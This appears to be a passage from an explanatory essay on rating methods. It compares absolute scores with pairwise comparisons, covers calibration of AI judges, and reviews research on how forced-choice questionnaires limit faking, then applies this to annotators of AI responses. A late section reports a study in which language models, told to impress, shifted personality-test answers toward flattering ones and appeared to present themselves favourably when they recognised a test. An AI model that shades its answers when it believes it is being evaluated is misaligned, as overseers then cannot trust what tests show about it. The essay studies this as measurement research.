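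Huang and Zhou then ran both methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's pass mark until it rejected the correct share of papers, 59.5%, which did not change how the papers were ranked. They measured agreement with human decisions by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Direct scoring rose from 0.004 to 0.112, overtaking comparison at 0.079, with about a quarter as many calls to the model. Both results are poor, and rejecting every paper would still have been right more often. In the smaller sample, giving direct scoring the same compute budget as comparison and averaging five scores per paper raised its correlation to 0.48.

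Some of the apparent advantage of comparison was also an artefact. Huang and Zhou rescaled the Elo ratings to run from 1 to 10, which pulls them towards the middle of the scale, but didn't do the same to the direct scores.

A judge can therefore be far too generous and still put things in the right order. But here a single model scored every paper, so its general leniency could not make one paper look better than another. With many human raters, each with a different leniency, the order itself goes wrong, as it did for the responses worth 4 and 5. Moving one pass mark won't fix that, because each rater needs a separate correction.

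### Repairing absolute ratings

The simplest repair is centring, which means subtracting each rater's average from all of that rater's scores. If a score s is the true value t plus the rater's leniency d, then:

s - average(s) = (t + d) - (average(t) + d) = t - average(t)

Centring each rater's scores removes the leniency, but the results then depend on the average quality of the responses each rater saw. Suppose the lenient rater scored responses worth 3, 4 and 5 as 5, 6 and 7, and the severe rater scored responses worth 4, 5 and 6 as 3, 4 and 5. After centring, both sets become -1, 0 and 1, so the lenient rater's response worth 4 ties with the severe rater's response worth 5. The tie is better than the raw scores, which put the worse response 2 points ahead, but it's still wrong, because the severe rater had better responses to judge. Highland and Berkshire saw this problem in factories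 that compared workers only with others in their own department, since one department may have better workers than another.

Random assignment solves this only if each rater scores enough responses. If true values have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of nine randomly chosen responses is typically off by 1.5/√9, or half a point, and the average of a hundred by 0.15. For a rater with nine scores and a leniency of 0.3, centring would probably add more error than it removes. Centring also can't recover differences lost at the top of the scale.

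Correcting for drift requires centring ratings within each month or session. But if the January responses came from the old model and the June ones from the new model, both sets then average zero, and centring removes any real improvement along with the drift.

Centring across qualities is riskier still. It means subtracting a person's overall average from their scores for leadership, planning and so on, which removes halo but also removes real differences in all-round ability. Brown and colleagues point out that centring also makes the average correlation between the qualities negative, whatever the people are like. With 16 qualities, that average is about -0.07.

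Another remedy is to give all raters the same reference points before they start. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, printed a definition of each quality on the form, with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour. They compared 131 managers appraised on a standard form with 190 appraised later on the new one. The new ratings distinguished the qualities better and contained less random error. The groups came from different years and other parts of the form had also changed, so the definitions and examples may not explain all of the improvement. But in a laboratory experiment, raters who used the new form were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as people who had received training.

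Hoffman and colleagues explain that low leniency and low halo are poor evidence of accuracy, which is why the laboratory result matters. A manager who gives everyone lower and more varied marks will look less lenient and less prone to halo, whether or not the marks are deserved.

Reference points can also be finished examples with known scores. These have to cover the scale, because a rater who has seen only a 4, a 5 and a 6 must guess what a 1 or a 10 looks like. Huang and Zhou showed their model three similar papers with scores before it judged each new one. This made its scores slightly more generous, with an average error of 2.5 points instead of 2.1, and its ranking of the papers less accurate. They think the main reason was a narrow choice of examples. They had used only papers on which all human reviewers agreed, and none of these scored above 8. The average score of the three examples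 also varied less than half as much as the scores of the papers under review.

Developers can also correct for leniency and drift by including the same responses in every rater's work and repeating them over time. If a rater gives a 6 to a response with a trusted score of 4, the developer can subtract 2 from that rater's other scores. If a rater gives the same response a 4 in January and a 5 in June, that suggests a point of drift. One response isn't enough for a reliable estimate. If each score has a random error of 1 point, a drift estimate from eight repeated responses is typically off by √(2/8), or half a point, and an estimate from fifty by 0.2. This also works only if raters don't notice the repeats, since a rater who remembers giving a 4 will probably give a 4 again and hide the drift.

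Even a good estimate of a rater's leniency applies only to similar material. A rater may be generous to poems and strict about code, so a correction based on poems would make the code scores less accurate. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes the same limit for AI judges. Developers can label a small sample with a trusted judge and learn how a cheaper judge's answers relate to those labels, but the correction holds only while that relationship stays the same for new prompts and styles.

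In a public sample of 480 responses from Sood's data, the cheap judge gave 61% of them exactly 0.85 out of 1. Calibration can't restore the differences between those responses, because any correction based on the score alone will give them all the same new score. When the cheap judge's scores for two responses differed, the trusted judge agreed about which was better in 73.6% of pairs.

### Comparisons have a drift of their own

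A comparison has no scale on which a rater can become more generous, but its result depends on the rival response. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response one point better than its January rivals beats them 73% of the time. If the June rivals are two points better than the January ones, the same response beats them only 27% of the time, even though the raters' standards haven't changed.

Ranks have the same weakness. Highland and Berkshire noted that two small groups of workers may differ so much in ability that the same rank means very different things in each. The stretched ratings in Huang and Zhou share this problem, because the best paper in any batch gets a 10, even if the whole batch is poor. At the fixed pass mark, their comparison method also agreed much less with human decisions on the full set of submissions (kappa 0.076) than on the 232 selected papers (kappa 0.267). The full set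 had many more middling papers, close to the line between acceptance and rejection.

The set of responses being compared can change over time without lasting harm if the old and new sets overlap. If a developer compares January's responses only with each other, and June's only with each other, the Bradley-Terry model can place the responses within each month but can't estimate the gap between the months. If raters also compare some June responses with January ones, and the June responses win 88% of the time, the model places them about two points ahead. The January responses then serve the same purpose as repeated calibration items in ratings.

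Changing standards are harder to deal with because they affect one response more than the other, so they don't cancel in a comparison. If raters like detailed answers in January but have grown tired of them by June, a detailed answer that beat a concise one 60% of the time in January might win only 40% of the time in June. The developer can detect this change by giving raters some of the January pairs again in June. Without those repeated pairs, the 88% win rate for the June responses could mean that the model has improved, that the raters' taste has moved towards its style, or both.

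## How much forced choice reduces faking

Faking is deliberate, unlike most leniency and halo effects in ratings. Test designers have long hoped that forced choice would lead applicants to answer more honestly, because it stops them from claiming every attractive trait.

Published estimates of how much forced choice reduces faking range from almost completely to very little. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure faking.

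### Measuring a lie without knowing the truth

Nobody knows an applicant's true conscientiousness, so researchers compare the answers people give when they have a reason to fake with the answers they give when they don't. There are three common designs:

- Researchers ask one group to answer honestly and tell another to answer as an ideal job candidate would. If they assign people to the groups at random, any large difference in the averages comes from the instructions.
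- The same people answer twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. This also shows how far each person's score moves.
- Researchers compare real applicants with people who already have the job, or who take the test with nothing at stake.

Real applicants have reasons to fake, but they are also different people from the employees. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) lists hiring decisions, staff turnover and how seriously people take the test as other reasons why the groups' scores may differ. For example, if a company hires conscientious people and keeps them, its employees may be more conscientious than its applicants. The gap between the groups' scores would then understate the faking.

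Experiments that instruct people to fake show how much they can raise their scores, which is usually more than real applicants do. *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons* (Schulte, Kaup and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about 40 to 60% of applicants alter their answers. If half of a group raise their scores by 0.8 and the rest answer honestly, the group's average rises by only 0.4.

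Researchers usually express the rise as an effect size called d:

d = (average score with a motive to fake - average honest score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose honest scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and faked scores average 57.5. The gap is 0.75 standard deviations, so d is 0.75. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average faker scores higher than 77% of honest respondents. That share falls to 66% when d is 0.41 and to 52% when d is 0.06. A negative d means that the people with a motive to fake scored lower.

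Ordinary rating questionnaires are easy to fake. In a 1999 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and Ones, which Huber and colleagues cite, people who answered both honestly and faking scored higher when they faked, by between 0.47 standard deviations for agreeableness and 0.93 for emotional stability.

### A result near zero, and the military data behind it

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings, some simulated and some real. The overall inflation was 0.06, which, taken at face value, means that forced choice almost eliminates faking.

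Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, argued that this figure depends on a single source. Most of the people in the pooled data, over 120,000 of them, came from one study of TAPAS, a personality test developed for selecting US Army recruits. Meta-analyses give large samples more weight, so one study of that size can swamp the others. Suppose it finds a d of 0.03, while twenty experiments with 300 people each find 0.40:

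(120,000 * 0.03 + 6,000 * 0.40) / 126,000 ≈ 0.05

The weight would matter less if the large study had a clean honest group. But Trent and colleagues, whom Martínez and Salgado cite, pointed out that the supposedly honest recruits took the test alongside others that did count towards selection, and that nobody told them it was only for research. They probably thought it counted too. If the applicants inflated their scores by 0.40 and the "honest" recruits by 0.35, the comparison would show:

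(true average + 0.40) - (true average + 0.35) = 0.05

Any faking common to both groups cancels out when their scores are compared, just as a rater's leniency cancels out in a pairwise comparison. A small difference would then show that the groups behaved alike, without showing how easy the test is to fake. The suspicion that both groups faked rests on what the recruits probably believed, but it is plausible, and it concerns the study that contributed most of the data.

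Martínez and Salgado also found that Cao and Drasgow had double-counted people who answered under both conditions and had put some questionnaires in the wrong format category. Even so, the breakdown by format is informative. Inflation was 0.05 on questionnaires where people only picked a statement and 0.37 on those where they picked the most and least fitting statements. Cao and Drasgow reported that some of their findings about questionnaire design changed when they left out the large samples.

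### Real applicants and conscientiousness

For their own meta-analysis, Martínez and Salgado left out studies in which the honest answers looked doubtful. They kept 82 samples with 106,266 people and grouped the questionnaires by how they were scored. Most were quasi-ipsative, meaning that a person's scores on different traits partly depend on each other but don't add up to a fixed total.

The table shows the inflation they report for real applicants. The rating figures are averages of two earlier meta-analyses.

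| Trait | Ordinary ratings | Quasi-ipsative forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Openness to experience | 0.31 | -0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.14 | -0.09 |

Martínez and Salgado conclude that forced choice resists faking and strongly recommend it for hiring. Their figures support this conclusion for four of the traits. But faking raised conscientiousness scores almost as much under forced choice as under ratings, and they describe conscientiousness as the best personality predictor of job performance when measured by forced choice.

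Applicants may be accepting a lower score on one trait to get a higher score on another. If a block pairs "I finish things on time" with "I enjoy new ideas", an applicant for an office job will probably choose the first. This raises their conscientiousness score and lowers their openness score, which would fit the -0.21 in the table. An average over all five traits hides this, because the losses offset the gains.

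The near-tie between 0.35 and 0.37 is uncertain. The rating figure was 0.29 in one earlier meta-analysis and 0.45 in the other, so forced choice does slightly worse than the first and clearly better than the second. Those meta-analyses also covered different tests and jobs. The forced-choice figure for conscientiousness comes from nine samples with 93,840 people, whereas the one for extraversion comes from eight samples with 6,866. One or a few very large samples apparently dominate the conscientiousness result, and Martínez and Salgado criticised the earlier work for the same weakness.

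Support for the claim that quasi-ipsative questionnaires resist faking best depends on the study design. When the same people answered twice, conscientiousness rose by 0.41 on quasi-ipsative questionnaires and by 1.08 on fully ipsative ones, where the scores add up to a fixed total. Among real applicants the order reversed, with 0.35 for quasi-ipsative and 0.15 for ipsative. The ipsative figures come from 366 and 912 people, too few to settle which format resists faking better.

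### Matched questionnaires

The fairest comparison uses the two formats to measure the same traits in the same setting. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis limited to studies with such matched questionnaires. Faking raised scores by 0.75 on the rating versions and 0.41 on the forced-choice versions. For traits that the situation rewarded, the figures were 0.99 and 0.61.

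Forced choice removed about 45% of the score inflation from faking overall, and 38% of it for the traits that people had most reason to fake. On those traits, the average faker still outscored about 73% of honest respondents, compared with 84% with absolute ratings.

The three meta-analyses agree more than their headline figures suggest. Cao and Drasgow's 0.06 is an average over many traits, including some that applicants had no reason to claim, and a doubtful comparison dominates it. Martínez and Salgado's 0.35 is for one trait that nearly every employer wants. All three found more inflation on the traits that matter for the job. The best estimate, from the matched studies, is that the format itself removes somewhat less than half of the inflation. The effect may differ in real hiring, but the field evidence is too uneven to estimate by how much.

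Huber and colleagues measured the reduction in an experiment with 652 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had recently held a job and who passed attention checks. Some rated single statements covering 15 traits. Others chose between two statements in each of 100 pairs, matched either loosely or closely for how good the statements sounded. When told to answer as an ideal employee would, people raised their scores by an average of 0.81 on the ratings, but by only 0.28 on the loosely matched pairs and 0.27 on the closely matched ones.

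On the rating scales, fakers raised their scores on all 15 traits. On the loosely matched pairs, they concentrated on traits an employer would notice. Drive rose by 0.61, compared with 0.98 on the rating scales, while sensitivity to other people fell by 0.19, compared with a rise of 0.52. The average rise on the pairs was low largely because it included traits that fakers had let fall or left alone. For drive, the pairs removed about 38% of the inflation, the same share that Speer and colleagues found for traits the situation rewards.

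### Less inflation can still mean a worse ranking

Suppose three applicants deserve scores of 3, 4 and 5. If they all exaggerate by 2 points, they get 5, 6 and 7. The average rises by 2 points, but the best applicant still comes first. If only the weakest applicant fakes and goes from 3 to 6, the average rises by just 1 point, but the company hires the weakest applicant.

Average score inflation doesn't show how much harm faking does. Schulte and colleagues explain that it matters when applicants have to reach a fixed pass mark. When a company wants the best few people, it needs to know whether those who would score highest honestly still score highest when everyone has a reason to fake. Bürkner also doubts that inflation alone captures how easy a questionnaire is to fake.

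Schulte and colleagues tested both formats in an online experiment with 573 people in Germany, two thirds of them students. One group rated 42 statements from 1 to 7. The other saw the same statements in 119 pairs and marked on a nine-point scale which statement described them better and by how much. This isn't a plain choice, but raising one statement still lowers the other. Everyone first answered honestly, then read an advertisement for a project manager and answered again as if trying to get the job. The four best "applicants" won €50 each.

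The table shows how much faking raised scores, in standard deviations of the honest scores, and how much of the difference between two people's honest scores remained when they faked. A value of 1 would mean that someone who was one standard deviation ahead when answering honestly stayed exactly that far ahead, and 0 means that the lead disappeared.

| Trait | Inflation, ratings | Inflation, pairs | Honest lead kept, ratings | Honest lead kept, pairs |
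|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 2.67 | 2.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Extraversion | 2.00 | 1.51 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.97 | 1.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.11 | 2.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The pairs reduced inflation on three of the four traits, but on those three they also preserved less of the real differences between people. For emotional stability, the correlation between people's honest and faked scores was 0.16 with ratings and 0.04 with pairs. A company choosing among these fakers would have learned little about their real personalities from the ratings and almost nothing about their conscientiousness from the pairs.

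One possible explanation is that comparative answers are hard to fake well. When an applicant changes an answer to look more conscientious, he also lowers his score on the trait the other statement measured, where an honest answer might have served him better. Among the people who tried hardest to fake, those with high honest scores tended to end up below those with low ones on most traits. Schulte and colleagues suspect that this link between trait scores is the cause, but their experiment could not confirm it. They ruled out the common alternative explanation that forced-choice scores are too imprecise, because the paired questionnaire was about as reliable as the ratings.

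Leaving out the badly matched pairs didn't solve the problem. The instruction to fake as well as possible produced far more inflation than most studies find, so the results apply best to determined fakers. Schulte and colleagues cite divided earlier research with plain choices: in one study from 2005, forced choice preserved honest differences better than ratings did, but in three others it showed no consistent advantage. According to *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, the benefit of forced choice has been clearest in differences between group averages, the measure least able to show whether faking changed how people rank.

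### Predicting performance with faked answers

Employers mostly care whether a test predicts how well people will work. Psychologists call this criterion-related validity and usually measure it as the correlation between test scores and an outcome such as job performance. Speer and colleagues found that matched rating and forced-choice questionnaires had similar validity overall, but that forced choice predicted better when people faked. This is the strongest evidence for forced choice, because better prediction matters more than lowering average scores.

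Huber and colleagues found no such advantage. They compared personality scores with participants' own reports of helpful and harmful behaviour at work, their education and grades, and results on a test of handling emotional situations. Besides the honest group and the group told to fake, a third group was told that people with traits employers want could qualify for a chance at a $10 bonus. The table shows average correlations across the 23 trait-outcome pairs that were strong enough to analyse.

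| Condition | Ratings | Forced choice, loosely matched | Forced choice, closely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a bonus | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Told to fake | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Told to fake, general factor removed | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The differences between formats under faking were too small to rule out chance. The ratings predicted just as well when people faked their answers as when they answered honestly, although honest and faked ratings of the same trait correlated at only 0.32 on average.

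The last row suggests why. When people faked the ratings, a single general factor accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, up from 36% when they were honest. With forced choice, its share never exceeded 22%. Huber and colleagues think this factor partly reflects how well a person understands what an ideal employee is like. Someone who knows which answers an employer wants may also know how to behave at work, so the faked score predicts performance without measuring personality. Once they removed the factor statistically, the ratings predicted almost nothing.

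In a summary by HumRRO, the research organisation where he works, Huber says a company that wants conscientious employees might end up with people who merely know how to appear conscientious. Whether that is a failure depends on what the company wanted from the test.

The meta-analysis should carry more weight than one experiment with mostly self-reported outcomes. But Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, describe earlier reviews as inconsistent on how faking affects prediction. Forced choice also has drawbacks when nobody fakes. Kleinbub and Seitz (2026), in *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ*, say it works well against faking but note that its scores are often too unreliable for decisions about individuals.

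### From applicants to annotators

We can't conclude that pairwise comparison removes 40% of dishonesty from AI feedback, because many dishonest annotators could answer dishonestly without giving up anything they want.

A contractor may want his own company's model to look good. With ratings, he can give every one of its responses a 7. If he has to compare two of its responses, he can't favour both, so the comparison limits faking much as forced choice does in a questionnaire. But if one response comes from a competitor's model, the comparison doesn't limit him, because he only wants his own company's response to win and can pick it every time.

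In this setting, dishonesty matters if it changes which response wins. Average inflation doesn't measure this, because raising every response's score by the same amount leaves the winner unchanged. Research on rank order comes closer to measuring it, and forced choice has no clear advantage in that research.

The disappointing results from forced-choice questionnaires don't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons either. Applicants may accidentally distort their own scores because each choice affects two traits at once. An annotator who judges two responses on overall quality has only one criterion, so he is unlikely to work against his own aim by accident. If anything, that makes a comparison easier to fake competently than a forced-choice questionnaire.

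The effect of incentives probably carries over to annotators, at least in outline. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the chance of a bonus raised ratings by only 0.13, while telling people to fake raised them by 0.81. With so little faking for the bonus, the formats barely differed. The participants had also heard that false answers could disqualify them. An annotator with little to gain from a particular result may likewise have little reason to lie in either format, while one determined to change the model will behave more like the people told to fake.

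A developer could test which format is easier to manipulate by having annotators judge the same 200 pairs of responses twice, with half the annotators scoring each response and half choosing the better one. The first time, they would judge only quality. The second time, they would earn a bonus whenever a response marked in advance came out ahead. If the winner changed in 20 pairs with scoring and 60 with choosing, comparisons would be easier to manipulate, even if the average score had risen by a full point.

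## Why the options must look equally good

Forced choice limits faking only if applicants can't tell which statement the employer would prefer. If one statement sounds good and the other bad, an applicant can pick the good one. Test designers therefore put statements that look equally good, or equally bad, in the same block, a practice called desirability matching.

### How designers build a matched block

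A designer first asks people to rate how desirable each statement is, whether or not it is true of them. The designer then pairs statements that have similar ratings but measure different traits. The finished pairs also need to be checked, because a statement can look better or worse depending on what stands beside it.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gives a full list of such pairs, with each statement's desirability scored from 1 to 9. "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily" are well matched because both score 8.07. "Avoid contacts with others" scores 2.17, so pairing it with the statement about chores would make the more desirable answer obvious.

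Suppose "Make friends easily" describes an applicant better than the statement about chores, by one point in the Bradley-Terry model. If he is honest, he picks it 73% of the time. Now suppose he wants to impress, and each point of desirability adds half a point to a statement's appeal. The two statements are equally desirable, so both gain the same amount and he still picks the first 73% of the time.

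Suppose another applicant, a loner, gets the unmatched pair. "Avoid contacts with others" describes him better than the statement about chores, again by one point. He too picks the truer statement 73% of the time when he is honest. But when he wants to impress, the statement about chores gains 2.95 points more than the other one, and he picks "Avoid contacts with others" only 12% of the time.

### Where matching fails

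General ratings of desirability may not fit a particular job. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* cites an experiment in which people claimed to be more agreeable when applying for a job as a nurse than for one as a manager. A pair of options that look equally good for managers could therefore have an obvious answer for nurses.

*Spotting the "ideal" personality response* (Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues, 2021) measured how much 436 people agreed on the answer an ideal applicant would give. They agreed only slightly when the statements in a block were most closely matched in desirability, and noticeably more as the matching got worse. Even in the most closely matched blocks, however, the desirability of the statements differed between jobs.

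Averages can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give one statement a 9 and the other half give it a 5, it averages 7 and seems equal to a statement that everyone rates 7. Yet the first half would clearly prefer the first statement, and the other half would clearly prefer the second.

A third problem is that people notice smaller differences when they see two statements together. Someone who rates statements one at a time on a five-point scale may give both a 4 and still think one is slightly better. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* did much the same when they preferred one of two AI responses they had scored equally. Even a small difference is enough for a determined faker, who only needs to know which statement looks better.

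### Finding the blocks that people can fake

The Faking Mixture Model, which *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* introduces, estimates how easy each block is to fake. It assumes that a person under pressure answers each block either honestly or by ranking the statements by how desirable they look:

P(answer) = P(fake) * P(answer if faking) + (1 - P(fake)) * P(answer if honest)

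The probabilities of honest answers come from responses the same people gave when they had no reason to fake. The model then estimates how people answer when they fake. A block of three statements can be ranked in six ways. If the fakers' answers are spread evenly over the six, they don't agree on a best answer. If most fakers choose the same order, the statements are badly matched.

To measure this, the model takes the share of fakers who choose each order, subtracts one sixth, squares the result and adds up the six squares. The total is 0 if the fakers are spread evenly, 0.33 if they split equally between two orders, and 0.83 if they all choose the same one. The chance that a person fakes a block is:

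P(fake) = Φ(θ + α)

Here θ is the person's general readiness to fake, and α is the block's total converted to the scale of a normal distribution. Φ converts θ + α back into a probability. A more obvious best answer therefore makes faking more likely.

In the test of the model, 1,244 people answered first honestly and then as if they were applying for a master's degree in psychology. One group saw 20 blocks of statements matched using ratings by 33 psychology students. The other group saw the same blocks, except that seven had one statement replaced with a highly desirable one. All seven were easier to fake than the originals.

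The matched blocks had problems too. One contained "I like to talk to strangers", "I have difficulty imagining things" and "I worry about things", and fakers clearly preferred to put the statement about strangers first. In another, they agreed that "I love big parties" belonged last. The totals ranged from 0.02 for the best block to 0.19 for the worst. Because the instructions had made people very willing to fake, the average person still had about an 83% chance of faking the best block and a 98% chance of faking the worst.

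One likely reason is that the students had rated how desirable the statements were in general, while the applicants were thinking about a university place. Matching single statements is therefore worth doing but isn't enough. Designers should also test the finished blocks and drop the worst ones.

An even spread of answers does not prove that people answered honestly, though. They may have guessed, fallen back on the truth, or faked according to different ideas of what the university wanted. The model assumes that everyone sees the same statements as desirable, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

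### A matched questionnaire that did not reduce faking

Young (2018), in *Faking Resistance of a Forced-Choice Measure of the Dark Triad*, tested forced choice on three traits that most people would rather not admit to: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Young paired the statements using experts' ratings of how socially desirable each one was. The 705 participants, all working in the United States, answered both the pairs and ordinary rating scales, first honestly and then as an ideal job applicant would.

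The table shows how far the average score moved when people faked, in standard deviations of the honest scores. Young scored the choices with two statistical models.

| Trait | Ratings | Forced choice, MUPP-2PL model | Forced choice, Thurstonian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | +1.13 | +1.22 | +1.35 |
| Machiavellianism | -0.28 | -0.36 | -0.89 |
| Psychopathy | -0.36 | -0.50 | -1.17 |

Scores moved further with forced choice on every trait, although the smaller difference for Machiavellianism could be due to chance. People exaggerated their narcissism, although Young had expected them to hide all three traits. When faking, 550 of the 705 chose "I can make anybody believe anything I want them to" over "Rules are made to be broken".

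The pairs may have exaggerated the faking because each choice affects two traits. Someone who claims to be persuasive in that pair raises their narcissism score and lowers their psychopathy score. On a rating scale, they would have had to change two answers to do both.

Young suggests that statements that are equally undesirable in a person may not be equally undesirable in an employee. The experts gave "People who are stupid enough to get ripped off usually deserve it" an average desirability rating of 1.17 out of 5, yet someone imagining a job in sales might think an employer would like it. Participants' scores on the rating scales also varied more when they faked than when they were honest, so they seem to have had different ideas of the ideal applicant.

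*Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?* (Valone and Meade, 2024), apparently the journal version of this study, concludes that forced choice can fail even when designers follow best practice. Participants were told to fake, which might make the changes in the table larger than they would be in real hiring, but that doesn't explain why the changes were larger with forced choice.

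### Do both formats carry the same information?

Bäckström and Björklund (2023) make a more general objection in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*. They argue that forced choice can recover nearly everything in a set of ordinary (Likert) ratings, including the part that comes from wanting to look good.

One study used real ratings from 3,229 people to simulate what each person would have chosen in blocks of three statements. The highest-rated statement in a block counted as "most like me" and the lowest-rated as "least like me", with ties broken at random. Some statements were reversed, so a block could set being sociable against being disorganised. Scores from the simulated choices correlated with the original scores at 0.73 to 0.84 with 20 such blocks, and at 0.97 or higher with 1,000.

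In a second questionnaire, with more flattering and unflattering wording, people who scored well on one trait tended to score well on the others. The average correlation between traits was 0.34 in the ratings and about 0.24 in the simulated choices, so most of this overlap remained in the choices. Bäckström and Björklund think that desirability may cause part of the overlap.

But the simulation can't show how people behave when they see statements side by side, because it calculated every choice from ratings they had already given. It also didn't match the statements in each block for desirability, so its result helps explain why unmatched forced choice fails but is less informative about matched blocks.

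However, matching the options can make it harder to tell people apart. Imagine that Ann is tidy and sociable and Ben is neither. If they have to choose between "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", neither has a clear preference, so their answers don't distinguish them. If the choice is between "Get chores done right away" and "Avoid contacts with others", Ann picks the first and Ben the second. Researchers call this a mixed-keyed pair, because agreeing with one statement raises a trait score and agreeing with the other lowers one. We learn more about Ann and Ben from this pair, but one option obviously looks better.

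Other test designers reply that a questionnaire needs only some mixed blocks. In one experiment, people answered one of four versions of a 20-block questionnaire, first honestly and three months later as if applying for their dream job. Faking raised scores by 0.25 standard deviations on the best-matched version, which had three mixed blocks, but its honest scores agreed least with ordinary ratings. Faking raised scores by 0.70 on the worst-matched version, which had 12 mixed blocks, compared with 0.47 on the ratings. On a version with six mixed blocks, scores rose by 0.37 and agreed with the ratings nearly as well as those from the worst-matched version. Badly matched forced choice can therefore be easier to fake than ratings, but including some mixed blocks can limit faking while keeping most of the agreement with ratings.

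Bäckström and Björklund would rather change the wording. If "I am reliable" becomes "I plan most days in advance", admitting the opposite is less embarrassing, and a designer can mix positively and negatively keyed statements without making the best answer obvious. Neutral wording would also help rating scales. But they accept that a neutrally worded statement can still look good or bad for a particular job.

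### Nine language models as respondents

Researchers now give personality questionnaires to language models too, to compare how they behave. Models also tend to choose flattering answers when they appear to recognise a test. Okada and colleagues tested whether matched pairs would reduce this tendency.

The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 statements, 30 times each, and averaged the ratings. As a check, they had the same models rate 100 trait words, and the results correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. They left out two statements about voting, and an optimisation program formed 30 pairs from the other 98, each pair covering two different traits. On the nine-point scale, the desirability ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 on average and by 0.18 at most.

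The respondents were nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with preset levels of five traits. It answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. In one format it rated each of the 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the other it made graded comparisons on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" through "about the same" to "right much more accurate". A graded comparison records how strong a preference is as well as its direction.

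For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction to impress:

d_z = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes

Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 results for each format. All 45 rating results showed a statistically significant shift towards the desirable answer, but only four of the matched-pair results did. The measured shift was smaller with matched pairs for every model, though it was still noticeable for some.

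The other 41 shifts may not have been zero. With 50 invented people and a correction for so many tests, d_z has to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. The researchers describe the shifts on ratings as similar in size to human faking, but that comparison is loose because studies of human faking use a different measure, d. d_z is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. If the 50 scores rise by half a point on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.25, d_z is 2, even if half a point is small compared with the differences between people.

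The matched pairs were usually worse than ratings at recovering the personalities that the researchers had assigned. For the pairs, most correlations between the assigned and measured traits were still 0.50 or above, which the researchers treat as acceptable. Ratings may have done better partly because that format collected 60 answers, while the paired format collected 30.

These correlations are for honest answers, so they don't show whether the pairs preserved the differences between the invented people when the models answered to impress. Suppose one invented person has a conscientiousness of +1 and another has -1. If the model answers "about the same" to every pair in order to impress, both scores move to about 0. The average change is about zero, so the questionnaire looks impossible to fake, but it no longer distinguishes the two people. This is a serious possibility, because faked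 comparisons preserved little of people's honest differences in the experiment by Schulte and colleagues.

The shifts may also be small because of how the statements were paired. Twelve of the 30 pairs count as mixed-keyed, and all 12 contain a statement about neuroticism, the only one of the five traits on which a high score is undesirable. If we relabel that trait as emotional stability, none of the pairs is mixed. Such pairs barely detect a rise in all the desirable traits at once, as long as the statements reflect their traits about equally strongly. But the models' scores rose in this way on the rating scales when the models tried to impress, so some of the improvement may come from the pairs' inability to measure such a rise.

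Okada and colleagues suggest matched pairs when the setting may encourage a model to describe itself favorably. They suggest ratings when the setting doesn't encourage this and the aim is to recover an assigned personality. They also warn that people could use matched pairs to make a model's self-presentation harder to detect.

### Matching pairs of AI responses

Two AI responses to the same request usually differ in length, tone and much else. Developers want raters to pick the better response, so matching the two on overall appeal would defeat the purpose. But developers could match them on a feature that might distract raters, such as length, and let quality vary.

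In the earlier business plan example, Response A pointed out the missing rent, while the slightly worse Response B opened with flattery, which reduced A's chance of winning from 60% to 43%. If an editor gives both responses the same opening, the flattery cancels out and A's chance returns to 60%.

One way to get matched pairs is to select them from a large collection. Suppose response lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words. Only about 6% of random pairs will be within 10 words of each other. If a fifth of those also match in tone, and half of the pairs that match in tone also agree with the user to the same extent, fewer than 60 of 10,000 pairs will remain.

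Rewriting wastes fewer responses, but it can change their quality. An editor who shortens an explanation may remove the step that made it clear. As with questionnaires, someone should check the finished pairs side by side, for instance by asking separate raters which response sounds warmer. Giving both responses a similar style may also make it harder for a contractor to recognise and favour his own company's model.

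Matching on length is reasonable when the extra words are padding. But suppose someone asks for a drug's side effects, and one response lists eight and the other three. If the developer cuts the longer list to match, the raters never see that it was more complete.

Tone can be part of quality too. An admiring remark adds nothing to a review of a business plan, but warmth matters in a reply to someone whose father has just died. A developer who matched the two responses in every pair on warmth would learn nothing from the comparisons about when people need it.

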